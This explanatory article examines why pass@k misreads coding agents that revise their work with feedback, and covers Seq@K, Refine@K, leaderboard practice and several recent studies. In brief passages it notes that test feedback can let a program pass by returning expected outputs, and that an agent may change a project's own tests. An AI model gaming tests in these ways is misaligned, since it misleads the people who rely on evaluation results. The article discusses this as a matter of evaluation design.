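# Why pass@k fails for coding tasks solved over several turns with feedback, and what replaces it

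## What does pass@k measure, and what does it assume?

Pass@k, the standard score for code written by language models, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task, each from the same prompt, passes a set of tests. If a model has a pass@10 of 60% on a collection of programming problems, ten attempts at a randomly chosen problem will include at least one that passes 60% of the time. Researchers settled on the measure after 2021, when a model typically wrote one short function and did nothing further. Coding agents now run their code, read the error messages, revise, and build on their earlier work, and it is much less clear what pass@k measures in those tasks.

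### Checking a program by running it

A program can be graded by running it. Someone writes a set of inputs and the correct output for each, a machine runs the candidate program on every input, and the candidate passes if all its outputs are correct. The procedure that decides whether a candidate passes is called the verifier. It is usually a test suite like this, but some benchmarks use a second model with a rubric to judge qualities that tests measure poorly, such as readability. Hidden tests count towards the score, but the model never sees them.

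Some earlier evaluations compared the candidate program's text with a reference solution, for instance using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. But two programs can share almost no text and still do the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) found that programs known to be wrong often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

Testing one program shows whether it works, but not how good the model is, because a language model draws each piece of its output at random from a weighted list of possibilities and can write a different program each time it gets the same prompt. The model therefore has some probability p of solving a given task on each attempt. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which their model's p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the last of these, a single attempt nearly always fails, but a hundred independent attempts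 have a 39% chance of including at least one success. It therefore makes sense to generate many programs when they are easy to test.

### Where the measure came from

In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) tried to translate pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary words, into working C++. They measured the "success rate at B", the share of test programs for which the system produced an accepted result within B trials. Each trial was one compilation and one run on public tests. The system then submitted a single program, which was also run on hidden tests. With 100 trials, their best method succeeded on 44.7% of programs, compared with about 25% when the system used the most likely translation of every line.

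Those trials were not independent. When a program failed to compile, the best method used the compiler's error message to work out which part was at fault, and steered later trials away from it. The predecessor of pass@k therefore allowed feedback between attempts. In that respect it was closer to the later measure Seq@K than to pass@k as people now use it. Seq@K is the share of tasks solved within K successive attempts, with feedback after each failure.

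The change came with Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues trained further on public code from GitHub. They credit the metric to Kulal and colleagues, but in their version the k programs are sampled separately from the model using the same prompt, with no search and no error messages. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub, and so the training data, already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem has a function's name and inputs, a short description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Codex-S, a variant with extra training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% and 77.5%, respectively.

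Pass@k then became routine. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) lists 1, 5 and 10 as the usual values of k in published comparisons, with 100 used occasionally.

### Estimating it from a finite number of runs

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single task, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

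Nobody knows p. What an evaluator has is a number of attempts, n, and a count of how many passed, c. The plainest procedure is to make exactly k attempts and score the task 1 if any of them passes and 0 otherwise. This is correct on average but noisy, since one lucky attempt moves the task from 0 all the way to 1. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts than they needed (n = 200, for k up to 100) and worked out how often a handful of k, taken from the n, would have contained no success at all. There are C(n, k) ways of choosing k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices consist entirely of failures. So the estimate is:

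1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When there are fewer than k failures, the second term is zero and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

If three of ten attempts pass and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The shortcut of putting the observed success rate, c/n = 0.3, into the first formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832 instead.

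The first figure is preferable because the counting formula is right on average, even though its answer may be further off in a particular case. If p really were 0.3, then 0.832 would be exactly right, but an evaluator who sees three successes in ten attempts does not know p. Suppose p is 0.3 and many evaluators each make ten attempts, with some seeing one success and others five. Their estimates would average about 0.76 with the shortcut, which is too low, and 0.832 with the counting formula.

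Any k of the n attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so each such group has probability (1 − p)^k of failing entirely, and the average over all the groups has the same expected value. The shortcut amounts to drawing k attempts from the pool *with replacement*. It can therefore count the same failure more than once, which makes k failures look likelier than they are and underestimates pass@k on average. Chen and colleagues found that this shortfall persists even when n is more than five times k. It also shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that could afford more samples would appear to have a better model. Sample sizes do differ in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024) cites the evaluation of the code model StarCoder, which used n = 200 for open models and n = 20 for models available only through a paid interface.

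With k = 1 the counting formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of attempts that passed.

### What the number takes for granted

The definition and its use as a score rest on five assumptions.

- The attempts are independent, so the result of one does not alter the chances of another.
- Every attempt starts from the same prompt and a clean state, with no files or messages left over from earlier tries.
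- A verifier picks out the successful attempt, if there is one, at no cost.
- Only full success counts, and a program that fails one test in fifty scores the same as an empty file.
- The cost of an attempt, in money, tokens or time, does not matter.

The mathematics of pass@k depends on runs being independent, which holds only within each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) states formally that each task has its own success probability and that runs are independent given those probabilities. A benchmark's pass@k therefore cannot be computed from its average pass@1. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every HumanEval problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 samples. It solved 70.2%, because its chances varied widely across problems and were close to zero on many.

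Pass@k assumes that a verifier is available to pick out a correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. When they instead submitted only the sample to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5% of problems, compared with 77.5% with the oracle. That 33-point difference depends on having the tests. The score also depends on how strict the tests are, and Adnan and Kuhn report that scores fell by roughly 20 to 30% across various models when other researchers added stricter tests to HumanEval.

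All five assumptions are reasonable in some settings, such as when a developer has a thorough test suite for a small function and can request a hundred versions, run them all in a few minutes and ship one that passes. The versions are separate draws, the tests already exist, and nobody reads the failures. Pass@100 is the right measure for this developer because it is the chance that at least one version in the batch passes. Comparing pass@5 with pass@10 also shows whether another five samples are worth requesting. The best temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, depends on k too, because variety helps when one success in a batch is enough but hurts a user who gets only one answer. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

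Chen and colleagues intended a wider use, however. They wrote that real programming often involves trying several approaches and fixing bugs, and that generating many samples and selecting one that passes "approximated" this process. This was a natural approximation for a model that never saw the result of running its code, but an agent does see that result.

### One debugging session

SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, includes a short worked example in one of its standard prompts. The bug report in the example concerns a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The model creates a file, copies the script into it and runs it. The script prints 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. The model uses this output to trace the error to the loop that looks for divisors, which stops one number too early and so never tries 2 on 4 or 3 on 9. It edits that line, runs the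 script again, gets the correct ten primes, 2 through 29, and submits.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompt, offers it tools such as a file editor, executes its commands and returns the output. The model and harness together make up the agent. A turn is one exchange, in which the model receives a message and responds, and this example has six. Feedback is whatever comes back to the model about its code. Here it is the wrong list of primes, but it can also be a bare "failed", test output, a critique or a user's comment. The trajectory is the whole record, from bug report to submission. The submission is one attempt. If hidden tests had rejected it, and the model had seen the rejection and submitted again, the second submission would have been a revision.

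Real sessions follow the same pattern but run longer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the output and takes the next action, until it submits a changed code repository and unit tests decide the result. Because the whole conversation goes back into the model at every step, token use grows with the square of the number of steps. This makes it harder to justify ignoring the compute that each attempt uses.

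When evaluators apply pass@k to agents, one attempt is an entire trajectory. Milletarì and Kundu define a sample as a sequence of actions, environment states and any exchanges with a user. Two separate sessions on fresh copies of the repository can still be independent, but the edits within a session are not, since the second run of the prime-number script makes sense only given the first.

### What leaderboards publish in late 2026

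The main coding-agent leaderboards now use the average result of a few complete runs as their main score. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, in the version of November 2026, specifies three attempts at each of 322 tasks from three benchmarks. The firm averages the three scores for each task, then averages across the tasks in each benchmark, and weights the benchmarks equally. It calls the result pass@1 for two of the benchmarks, correctly, since it is c/n with n = 3. The third, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, gives graded scores instead of all-or-nothing ones. A code change scores zero if it fails a check that would block a merge, and between 70 and 100% otherwise. Each row of the table gives the score, cost, token use and running time of an agent in a particular configuration.

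Other benchmarks report results in much the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* has 34 very long tasks, with up to 20 hours for each run. Its headline score is the mean of five runs, and it also shows the best and worst of the five. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, for command-line tasks, used five runs per task and included a margin of error. Its top two entries scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, a gap too small to rank one above the other. The older SWE-bench leaderboards give only the percentage of tasks solved.

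Pass@k with k above 1 is still used, but mostly as a supplement to pass@1. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3, the probability that all three attempts succeed. Senior SWE-Bench ranks models by pass@1. In July 2026, three models tied for first place at 34.7%, and pass@3 was used to break the tie.

SWE-rebench warns that teams reporting their own results may present pass@N as pass@1, or publish only the best of several runs. Presenting pass@N as pass@1 can greatly inflate a score. An agent that solves every task half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of 97%. Even when labeled correctly, an agent's pass@1 is the chance that a whole session ends in success, and it is the same whether the agent found the fix at once or broke the code twice on the way.

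## Which assumptions fail when each attempt builds on the last?

After a model reads why its program failed and edits the program, its chance of success is rarely the same as on the first attempt. The pass@k formula can't represent this change because it uses a single probability of success for each task. A more general formula drops the assumption that attempts are independent and includes pass@k as a special case.

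### Independence

Let h_t be the conditional success rate, the chance that attempt t succeeds given that every earlier attempt has failed. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − h_1. After that failure, the second attempt fails with probability 1 − h_2, and so on. All K attempts fail with a probability equal to the product of these terms, which gives:

success within K attempts = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t), for t from 1 to K

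This formula uses only the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds however the attempts affect one another. If a model makes independent attempts at a single task, h_t equals p on every attempt, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^K. With feedback, h_t rises if an error message exposes the bug, falls if the model keeps patching a bad idea, and is zero if the model submits the same failing program again.

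Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write both measures in the same notation in *Seq@K*, and the two differ only in the model's input. Under pass@k, the model draws every program from π(· | x), where x is the original prompt. Under Seq@K, it draws attempt t from π(· | x, H), where H is the record of earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Both measures use the same verifier and count a task as solved if any of the K programs passes.

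That difference can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A solves a task with probability 0.5 on its first attempt and 0.1 on each revision, while model B solves it with probability 0.3 on its first attempt and 0.6 on each revision.

| Chance of at least one success | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent attempts | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| B, independent attempts | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.657 |
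| A, revising | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| B, revising | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.888 |

Pass@3 ranks A first, by 0.875 to 0.657. When the models revise, B leads by 0.888 to 0.595, and it is already ahead after one revision. B would lead at three attempts with any revision rate above about 0.24, which is lower than its own first-attempt rate. These numbers are invented, but Yen and colleagues found that real models often change rank too. Collecting more fresh samples would not reveal the problem, because they don't measure revision rates. Ten thousand would estimate A's first-attempt rate of 0.5 and B's of 0.3 to within about a percentage point, but would provide no information about their revision rates of 0.1 and 0.6.

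Chen and colleagues' approximation, which uses many samples in place of debugging, is good when h_t stays near p, but it can fail completely when the model needs a fact that only running the code will reveal. Suppose a project depends on a library version with a renamed function, and the prompt doesn't mention the change. Every fresh attempt calls the old name, so pass@100 is close to zero. An agent that runs its code once may find the new name in the error message and correct the call. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give a similar example in which an agent must find the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the director before it can look up the nationality, so fresh attempts with only one search each won't be enough, however many it makes.

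In some models, revisions clearly depend on the attempts before them. On two sets of Python problems, Yen and colleagues found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. If the tests are deterministic, a copy is certain to fail.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the more careful comparison. They had gpt-5.4-mini make six attempts at each of 75 real bugs in Python projects. Of 449 usable attempts, 268 passed. They then retried each of the 181 failures five times from the original files. One retry repeated the first prompt unchanged, and the other four added a memory of the failure: the transcript, a lesson the model had written, a digest of the failing tests, or both the lesson and the digest.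 The plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. This is half the first-attempt rate, mainly because hard bugs account for a disproportionate share of the failures, so the plain retry is the right baseline for judging memory. Adding memory raised the rate by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

In that experiment, a retry with feedback may have been little better than an independent one or a good deal better, since the confidence intervals reach as high as 19 points. The gains may have been modest because the agent could already run the tests within each attempt. The first-attempt success rate would then already include much of the benefit of feedback, and the record of an earlier failure would partly repeat what the agent could find out during a new attempt.

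Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that failed attempts do harm. In his model an attempt is a chain of tool calls, and a failure leaves errors in the context that make each later call more likely to go wrong. The first attempt succeeds with probability p_0 and every later one with a lower probability p_1, so the general formula becomes:

success within K attempts = p_0 + (1 − p_0)[1 − (1 − p_1)^(K−1)]

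Yang applies this model to a commercial agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. A constant success rate of 76.1% would have given 98.6%, and the model gives 81.2% if p_1 is 0.113. This fit is not evidence of contamination, because Yang chose p_1 to reproduce that figure. Success rates also fall because the tasks left unsolved are harder. Two other agents in the paper retried from scratch, so earlier attempts could not contaminate their context, yet they fell 35 and 37 percentage points short of the constant-rate prediction. Yang calls clearing the context before every retry "always beneficial", but that assumes p_1 is lower than p_0, and it would be bad advice for model B.

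### The same prompt and a clean machine

The growing context may affect later attempts. Under pass@k, every attempt starts from the same prompt, whereas a revising model usually reads its earlier programs, the errors they produced and its own comments on them. Chen and colleagues observed in 2021 that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap was wider in larger models. A request for a revision nearly always contains buggy code, but it also tells the model that the code is wrong.

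*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved performance significantly. This remedy suits tasks where old turns do not matter, which is rarely true of debugging. The effect may also be weaker in current agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarizing work on self-conditioning, reports that the effect disappears when the model reasons before answering.

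There is little direct evidence from coding. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a local coding system that makes a few quick tries and then switches to slower tries with reasoning. In one configuration, two runs that started a new conversation at the switch solved 59 of 62 and 52 of 58 remaining exercises. Two runs that kept the old conversation solved 51 of 56 and 56 of 65. The paper describes the benefit of starting a new conversation as likely but modest, with its size not established. That seems fair, since there were only four runs and the two groups' success rates overlap.

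*Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that an agent may also change the machine it works on by installing packages, filling a database, editing configuration files and starting services. A retry from the original repository loses all of this, and a saved list of code changes keeps only the files under version control. State left over from an earlier attempt can help the next one, as when a difficult dependency is already installed, or hurt it, as when a database is halfway through a conversion. Pass@k requires the evaluator to wipe everything between attempts. Ye and colleagues also did this, so their experiment measures the value of information about a failure but not the value of work already done.

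Users mostly keep the machine's state between rounds, which can change the results a great deal. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), the success rate fell from 46.7% in round one to 7.7% in round ten when the workspace carried over, but stayed roughly level when rounds were isolated.

### The verifier and the cost of an attempt

Pass@k uses the tests only to grade programs, but a revising loop also puts the test results into the next prompt, where they help the model write the program. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that detailed feedback shows the model part of what the verifier grades. This feedback can include the expected outputs, so a program could pass by returning those outputs for the tested inputs. A score from a revising loop means little unless the evaluator reports what feedback the model saw.

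One safeguard is to split the tests. *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training models to correct their own code, gives feedback from visible tests, stops when these pass, and then scores the final program on hidden tests. Pass@k counts a success if any of the k programs passes the tests used for scoring, but here only the last program counts, even if an earlier one would have passed the hidden tests.

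Attempts also no longer cost the same, so equal values of k can require different budgets. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a plain retry cost about $0.021, the transcript of one failure added $0.004, and a lesson added $0.009. These additions are small for a single retry, but a fifth attempt may include four transcripts. If the task takes 2,000 tokens and each failed attempt with its feedback adds 3,000, five independent attempts use 10,000 prompt tokens in total, while five successive revisions use 40,000.

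### Near misses

Pass@k gives no credit for a near miss. This is reasonable when a developer keeps only a version that passes, but when the agent continues from its last attempt, a near miss is a good starting point. Two agents that both score zero can therefore have very different chances of passing on the next attempt.

On one task in *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in a code editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each passed 91.7% of the tests in each of five attempts, but their pass@5 was zero. Output formatting details or an edge case probably caused the failures, and a single line of feedback might fix that kind of fault.

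All-or-nothing scoring can also hide differences between models on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), four models earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit they scored between 32.2 and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

Partial credit has its own problems, however. The simplest version is the share of target tests that a change fixes, which *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports alongside full success. A patch that fixes seven of ten failing tests scores 0.70, even if those seven all check one easy behavior and the other three check the main purpose of the task. To address this, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* weights its criteria and adds two kinds of rule. Failing an essential criterion caps the score, for example at 0.60, and violating a basic condition, such as by changing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Chen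 and colleagues decided against partial credit in 2021 and counted only full success. Earlier work on APPS, a collection of programming problems, had reported the share of tests passed, but only to reduce noise when few programs passed everything.

A program that fails its tests can still be useful to a programmer. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) showed HumanEval problems to 49 professional programmers and analyzed the answers of 46. For each problem, the programmers saw a reference solution and a program from one of five models of the time, and rated how useful the program would be as a starting point. They rated 90 of the 213 programs that failed their tests (42%) at least somewhat useful, along with all but two of the 77 that passed. Usefulness tracked the estimated effort of fixing the program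 (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than it tracked perceived accuracy (0.87).

The 42% is not an estimate of how often failing code is useful in general, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which test results and textual similarity to the reference disagreed. These included programs that failed but looked nearly right, which probably raised the figure. The programs were also short functions, and the raters could see the answer, so faults were easier to find. Still, the study shows that programmers found some failing programs useful even before agents could fix the code themselves.

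### Lost ground

Pass@k depends on the best of k results, so the order of the results doesn't affect it. This loses nothing when attempts are independent, because their order is arbitrary. When each attempt revises the last, the order shows whether the work is getting better. *Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) gives an example in which a system that writes whole repositories scored 86% on its first attempt, 63% on its second and 79% on its third. Most people would rather work with a system that went from 63% to 79% to 86%, but the best score is 86% in both cases. A user who kept the latest version from the real sequence would have the repository that scored 79%.

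A drop like this is a regression, in which a revision breaks something that used to work. Yen and colleagues had a model judge 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed every point in the feedback. Many of these still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. Such regressions were common in tasks with many separate instructions and less common in coding.

A retry can also fix the original bug but break other code. Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the successful retries. Retries that had seen the earlier test output were more likely than those that had not to fail tests that were unrelated to the bug and that the reference fix passes. They added this check after seeing the data, and it shows only an association. A score that uses only the tests for the original bug counts all of these retries as successes.

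### One label for several quantities

Some papers now use the name "pass@k" for procedures that do not fit its definition. In *Web-Bench*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) use pass@2 for a retry in which the model sees the error messages from its first attempt. They state that this is a "retry with error context" and argue that it is closer to how engineers work. That may be so, but it makes their pass@2 similar to Seq@2.

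The benchmark's design makes the number harder still to interpret. Each of its 50 web projects has 20 tasks in a fixed order, pass@1 counts only the tasks completed before the first failure, and a project ends when the model fails a task twice. In the worked example, the model completes five tasks, fails the sixth on its first attempt, and stops at the sixteenth, so its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@2 is 75%. A single successful retry could account for the entire 50-point gain, if the model repaired task 6 and then passed tasks 7 to 15 on the first attempt. The published scores are also the best of five runs.

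Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, took over the benchmark and the label. Their system opens a failing web application in a browser, runs diagnostic scripts on it and sends the results to the coding model. They define P@k as the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes, which sounds just like the definition from 2021. Their P@2 column includes:

- 35.3% for Xu and colleagues' original system, from the best of five runs
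- 21.5% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which starts a fresh conversation for the retry
- 44.5% for the model GLM-5 in the OpenHands harness, which continues the old conversation

The same paper also reports a conditional success rate, h_2 pooled over tasks, which is much easier to interpret. Of the 66 tasks that failed once and then received WatchPoint's diagnosis, 38 (57.6%) passed on the retry. With test errors alone, the same coding model recovered 45.1% on the same categories of project. But when GLM-5, a stronger coding model, received the diagnosis, P@2 fell from 44.5% to 37.7%. P@1 also fell, from 25.0% to 22.0%, so some of the decline may be variation between runs.

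*MURPHY* extends the label in a different way, reporting "pass@1" at Iter-1, Iter-3 and Iter-5. Iter-1 is an ordinary first attempt, and Iter-3 is a first attempt followed by up to two revisions with feedback. The label makes some sense because the system submits one final program for scoring, so the figure is the pass@1 of the whole loop. But comparing the Iter-3 figure with another model's plain pass@1 means comparing the result of up to three tries with the result of one.

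Clearer labeling takes little effort. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for programming contests, reserves Pass@1 for the first submission and uses Refine@K, which is nearly the same as Seq@K, for retries with feedback. For solved problems, the paper also reports the average turn at which the agent first succeeded.

### Where pass@k is still right

Most of these objections are to how people use pass@k, not to its definition, which covers only independent attempts. Yen and colleagues call pass@k "feedback-blind" but accept that it describes an agent that makes K attempts in parallel. For example, a team might start five agents overnight on five fresh copies of a repository and merge a version that passes. Pass@5 is the right measure for that team, even if each agent revised its own work, because no agent saw what the others did.

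Zhai and colleagues build this distinction into a measure they call PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run has up to T rounds of interaction with tools. They estimate it by applying the pass@k counting formula separately at each value of T. When T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

With both numbers, an evaluator can compare doubling the number of runs with allowing each run another round. Zhai and colleagues made this comparison with a small model on search questions, using 64 runs per question at each of five round limits. On questions that needed two unrelated lookups, the score stopped rising at two rounds, and beyond that point adding runs helped more than adding rounds.

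## Do models that lead on pass@k also make the best use of feedback?

A model that leads on pass@k often stays near the top when models can revise their work, but its pass@k is a poor predictor of how much feedback will help it. In the study that introduced Seq@K, two models with almost equal pass@5 scores finished 40 points apart once they could see which tests they had failed. The study also shows how much scores after revision depend on the kind of feedback.

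### How a Seq@K run works

In a Seq@K run, the model first attempts the task from the prompt alone. After a failure, the harness adds the program and some feedback to the record of earlier attempts, which the model sees when it writes its next program. The run ends when a program passes or the Kth attempt fails. For a single task, Seq@K is therefore the probability 1 − ∏(1 − h_t) from the previous section, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks.

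Reports of Seq@K scores should also state the feedback mode, because the same model can score very differently with different feedback. Yen and colleagues used three modes: a message saying only that the attempt failed, the verifier's output, and a critique written by a language model.

In one of their coding tasks, the model had to write a function that detects when an account balance drops below zero, then a second function that does this for several accounts. Sonnet 4.6 named its second function below_zero_main, and the tests failed. The feedback showed the failing call, which used the name any_account_below_zero. On its second attempt, Sonnet changed only the name and passed, so the run stopped. This task counts as unsolved for Seq@1 and solved for Seq@2 to Seq@5.

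The task was also defective, because the prompt never mentioned the name that the tests used. Under pass@k, a model could only guess the name. Yen and colleagues found 15 such tasks among their 100 coding tasks and excluded them from the comparisons below because they would have unfairly favored Seq@K.

Seq@K is harder to estimate than pass@k. Independent samples can be regrouped in any order, so the counting formula gives a fairly steady estimate from n samples. Revisions have a fixed order, so each run gives only one result per task. A five-attempt run also shows how the model would have done with a limit of three, but only approximately, because the prompts in this study told the model how many attempts it had.

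### Refine@K and the programming contests

In *ICPC-Eval*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed Refine@K for problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams submit programs to an automatic judge and try again if it rejects them. In real contests, teams make an average of 1.95 submissions for each problem they solve.

Xu and colleagues collected 139 problems from 11 recent contests and kept the 118 that a model could read as text and a program could check. The official tests were not public, so they had a language model write programs that generate random and extreme inputs, and they ran an accepted solution to get the correct outputs. For each problem, they then checked that the new tests rejected three programs known to be wrong.

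The feedback in Refine@K follows contest practice. If the program does not compile, the model gets the compiler's message. If the program fails one of the examples in the problem statement, the model gets the program's output beside the expected output. If it fails the hidden tests, the model gets only the type of error, such as a wrong answer or a timeout, so the feedback reveals very little about the tests that decide the score.

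Of the 15 models, o3-mini High did best, solving 34 problems for a Refine@5 of 28.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp solved 22.0% and DeepSeek R1 14.4%. The best model averaged 3.1 problems per contest, compared with 4.0 for human bronze medalists and 7.5 for gold medalists. Models have since improved, and *CP-Agent* reports a Refine@5 of 48.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can score high on Refine@5 without revising well, however, because the metric also counts problems solved on the first attempt. o3-mini High averaged 1.21 attempts over the 34 problems it solved, or 41 attempts in total, so it must have solved at least 27 on the first attempt. That is more than the 17 DeepSeek R1 solved within five attempts. R1 averaged 2.06 attempts per solved problem, so more of its score came from feedback. DeepSeek V3 solved five problems, all on the first attempt, and solved none of the others despite up to four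 revisions of each.

Xu and colleagues also compared revising with independent sampling for two pairs of models, each pair built on the same base model. The reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, solved more problems by revising at every K, while the non-reasoning models, V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did better with independent sampling. Xu and colleagues conclude that Refine@K is the more suitable measure of reasoning ability, but a measure isn't better just because it gives one type of model a higher score. The experiment does show that revising with feedback can beat independent sampling for one model but not for another built on the same base.

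Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, call their measure ISR@k (iterative success rate) and add the median number of iterations to a solution. The three measures share the same idea but differ in what the model can see.

| Measure | Earlier work in the prompt | Feedback from the scoring tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refine@K | The last attempt and its feedback | Type of error only |
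| ISR@k | All attempts and feedback | A failing case with the expected output, or the type of error and any error message |
| Seq@K | All attempts and feedback, by default | Depends on the mode |

A Refine@5 of 40% and an ISR@5 of 40% are therefore different achievements, even on the same problems.

### Four models on small Python tasks

Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmark variants, but the coding tests covered only four of the models and two of the benchmarks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro. These extend older collections of short Python problems by asking for a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. Removing defective tasks left 45 in MBPP Pro and 40 in HumanEval Pro. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs. "Failed tests shown" means the model received up to two failing calls after each attempt, with the expected and actual outputs.

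| Benchmark and model | Pass@5 | Seq@5, bare "failed" | Seq@5, failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro: Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| MBPP Pro: DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| MBPP Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| MBPP Pro: Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro: Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| HumanEval Pro: DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
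| HumanEval Pro: Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
| HumanEval Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |

Sonnet leads every column, so on these tasks the best model by pass@5 is also the best with feedback. The order of the other models changes with feedback. Gemini is last on HumanEval Pro by pass@5, but second when it is given the failed tests, 32 points ahead of DeepSeek. On MBPP Pro, feedback moves Gemini from seven points behind DeepSeek to 21 points ahead.

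The gaps between models change even more than their ranking. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst model grows from 10.8 points under pass@5 to 51.7 under Seq@5. On MBPP Pro it grows from 18.5 to 31.1, although with only 45 tasks and four models, the confidence interval for that change includes zero. Someone who saw only the pass@5 scores for HumanEval Pro could reasonably conclude that the choice of model hardly matters and pick the cheapest.

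Yen and colleagues tested how much worse a model chosen by pass@k performs with feedback than one chosen by Seq@k. They split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, drew a few tasks from one half, and picked the model that scored best on them. They then measured that model's Seq@5 on the other half, with failed tests shown, and repeated this over many random draws and with the halves swapped. With ten tasks from HumanEval Pro, the model picked by pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks, while the model picked by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. On MBPP Pro, the figures were 90.2% and 98.4%.

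Sonnet has the best pass@5 and the best Seq@5, but its pass@5 lead on HumanEval Pro is tiny, which explains this result. Over three runs of 40 tasks, Sonnet solved 43 out of 120 and DeepSeek 41. A sample of ten tasks will often put DeepSeek or Qwen ahead by luck, and both are far worse with feedback. Choosing one of the four models at random would have given 72.5% on average, so pass@5 was no help here. The differences in Seq@3 were large, which made them much easier to detect.

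The Seq@3 test was also cheaper, averaging $0.81 per selection compared with $1.02 for pass@5 on HumanEval Pro. Each revision has a longer prompt, but the runs ended sooner because the models succeeded earlier.

The direction of this result is not surprising, since a short test with feedback ought to predict performance with feedback better than a test without any. Its size is less certain, because the 26-point advantage on HumanEval Pro has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 45 points and depends on a pool of two models that used feedback well and two that used it badly. Yen and colleagues compared Seq@3 only with pass@5, not with other ways of spending the same money on independent samples. All the tasks were short functions, so the results don't show how the four models would rank on a large repository.

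### When feedback evens out the models

Feedback can also shrink the differences between models. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and its verifier reports which ones an answer broke. Across 30 tasks and seven models, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 33.3 points under pass@5 to 6.7 under Seq@5. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place at 50% to a tie for first at 100%.

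That climb is less impressive than it sounds, because every model reached at least 93% and four reached 100%. Once the models knew which instruction they had broken, nearly all of them could fix it. A 6.7-point gap is only two of the 30 tasks, so the ranking at that point means little.

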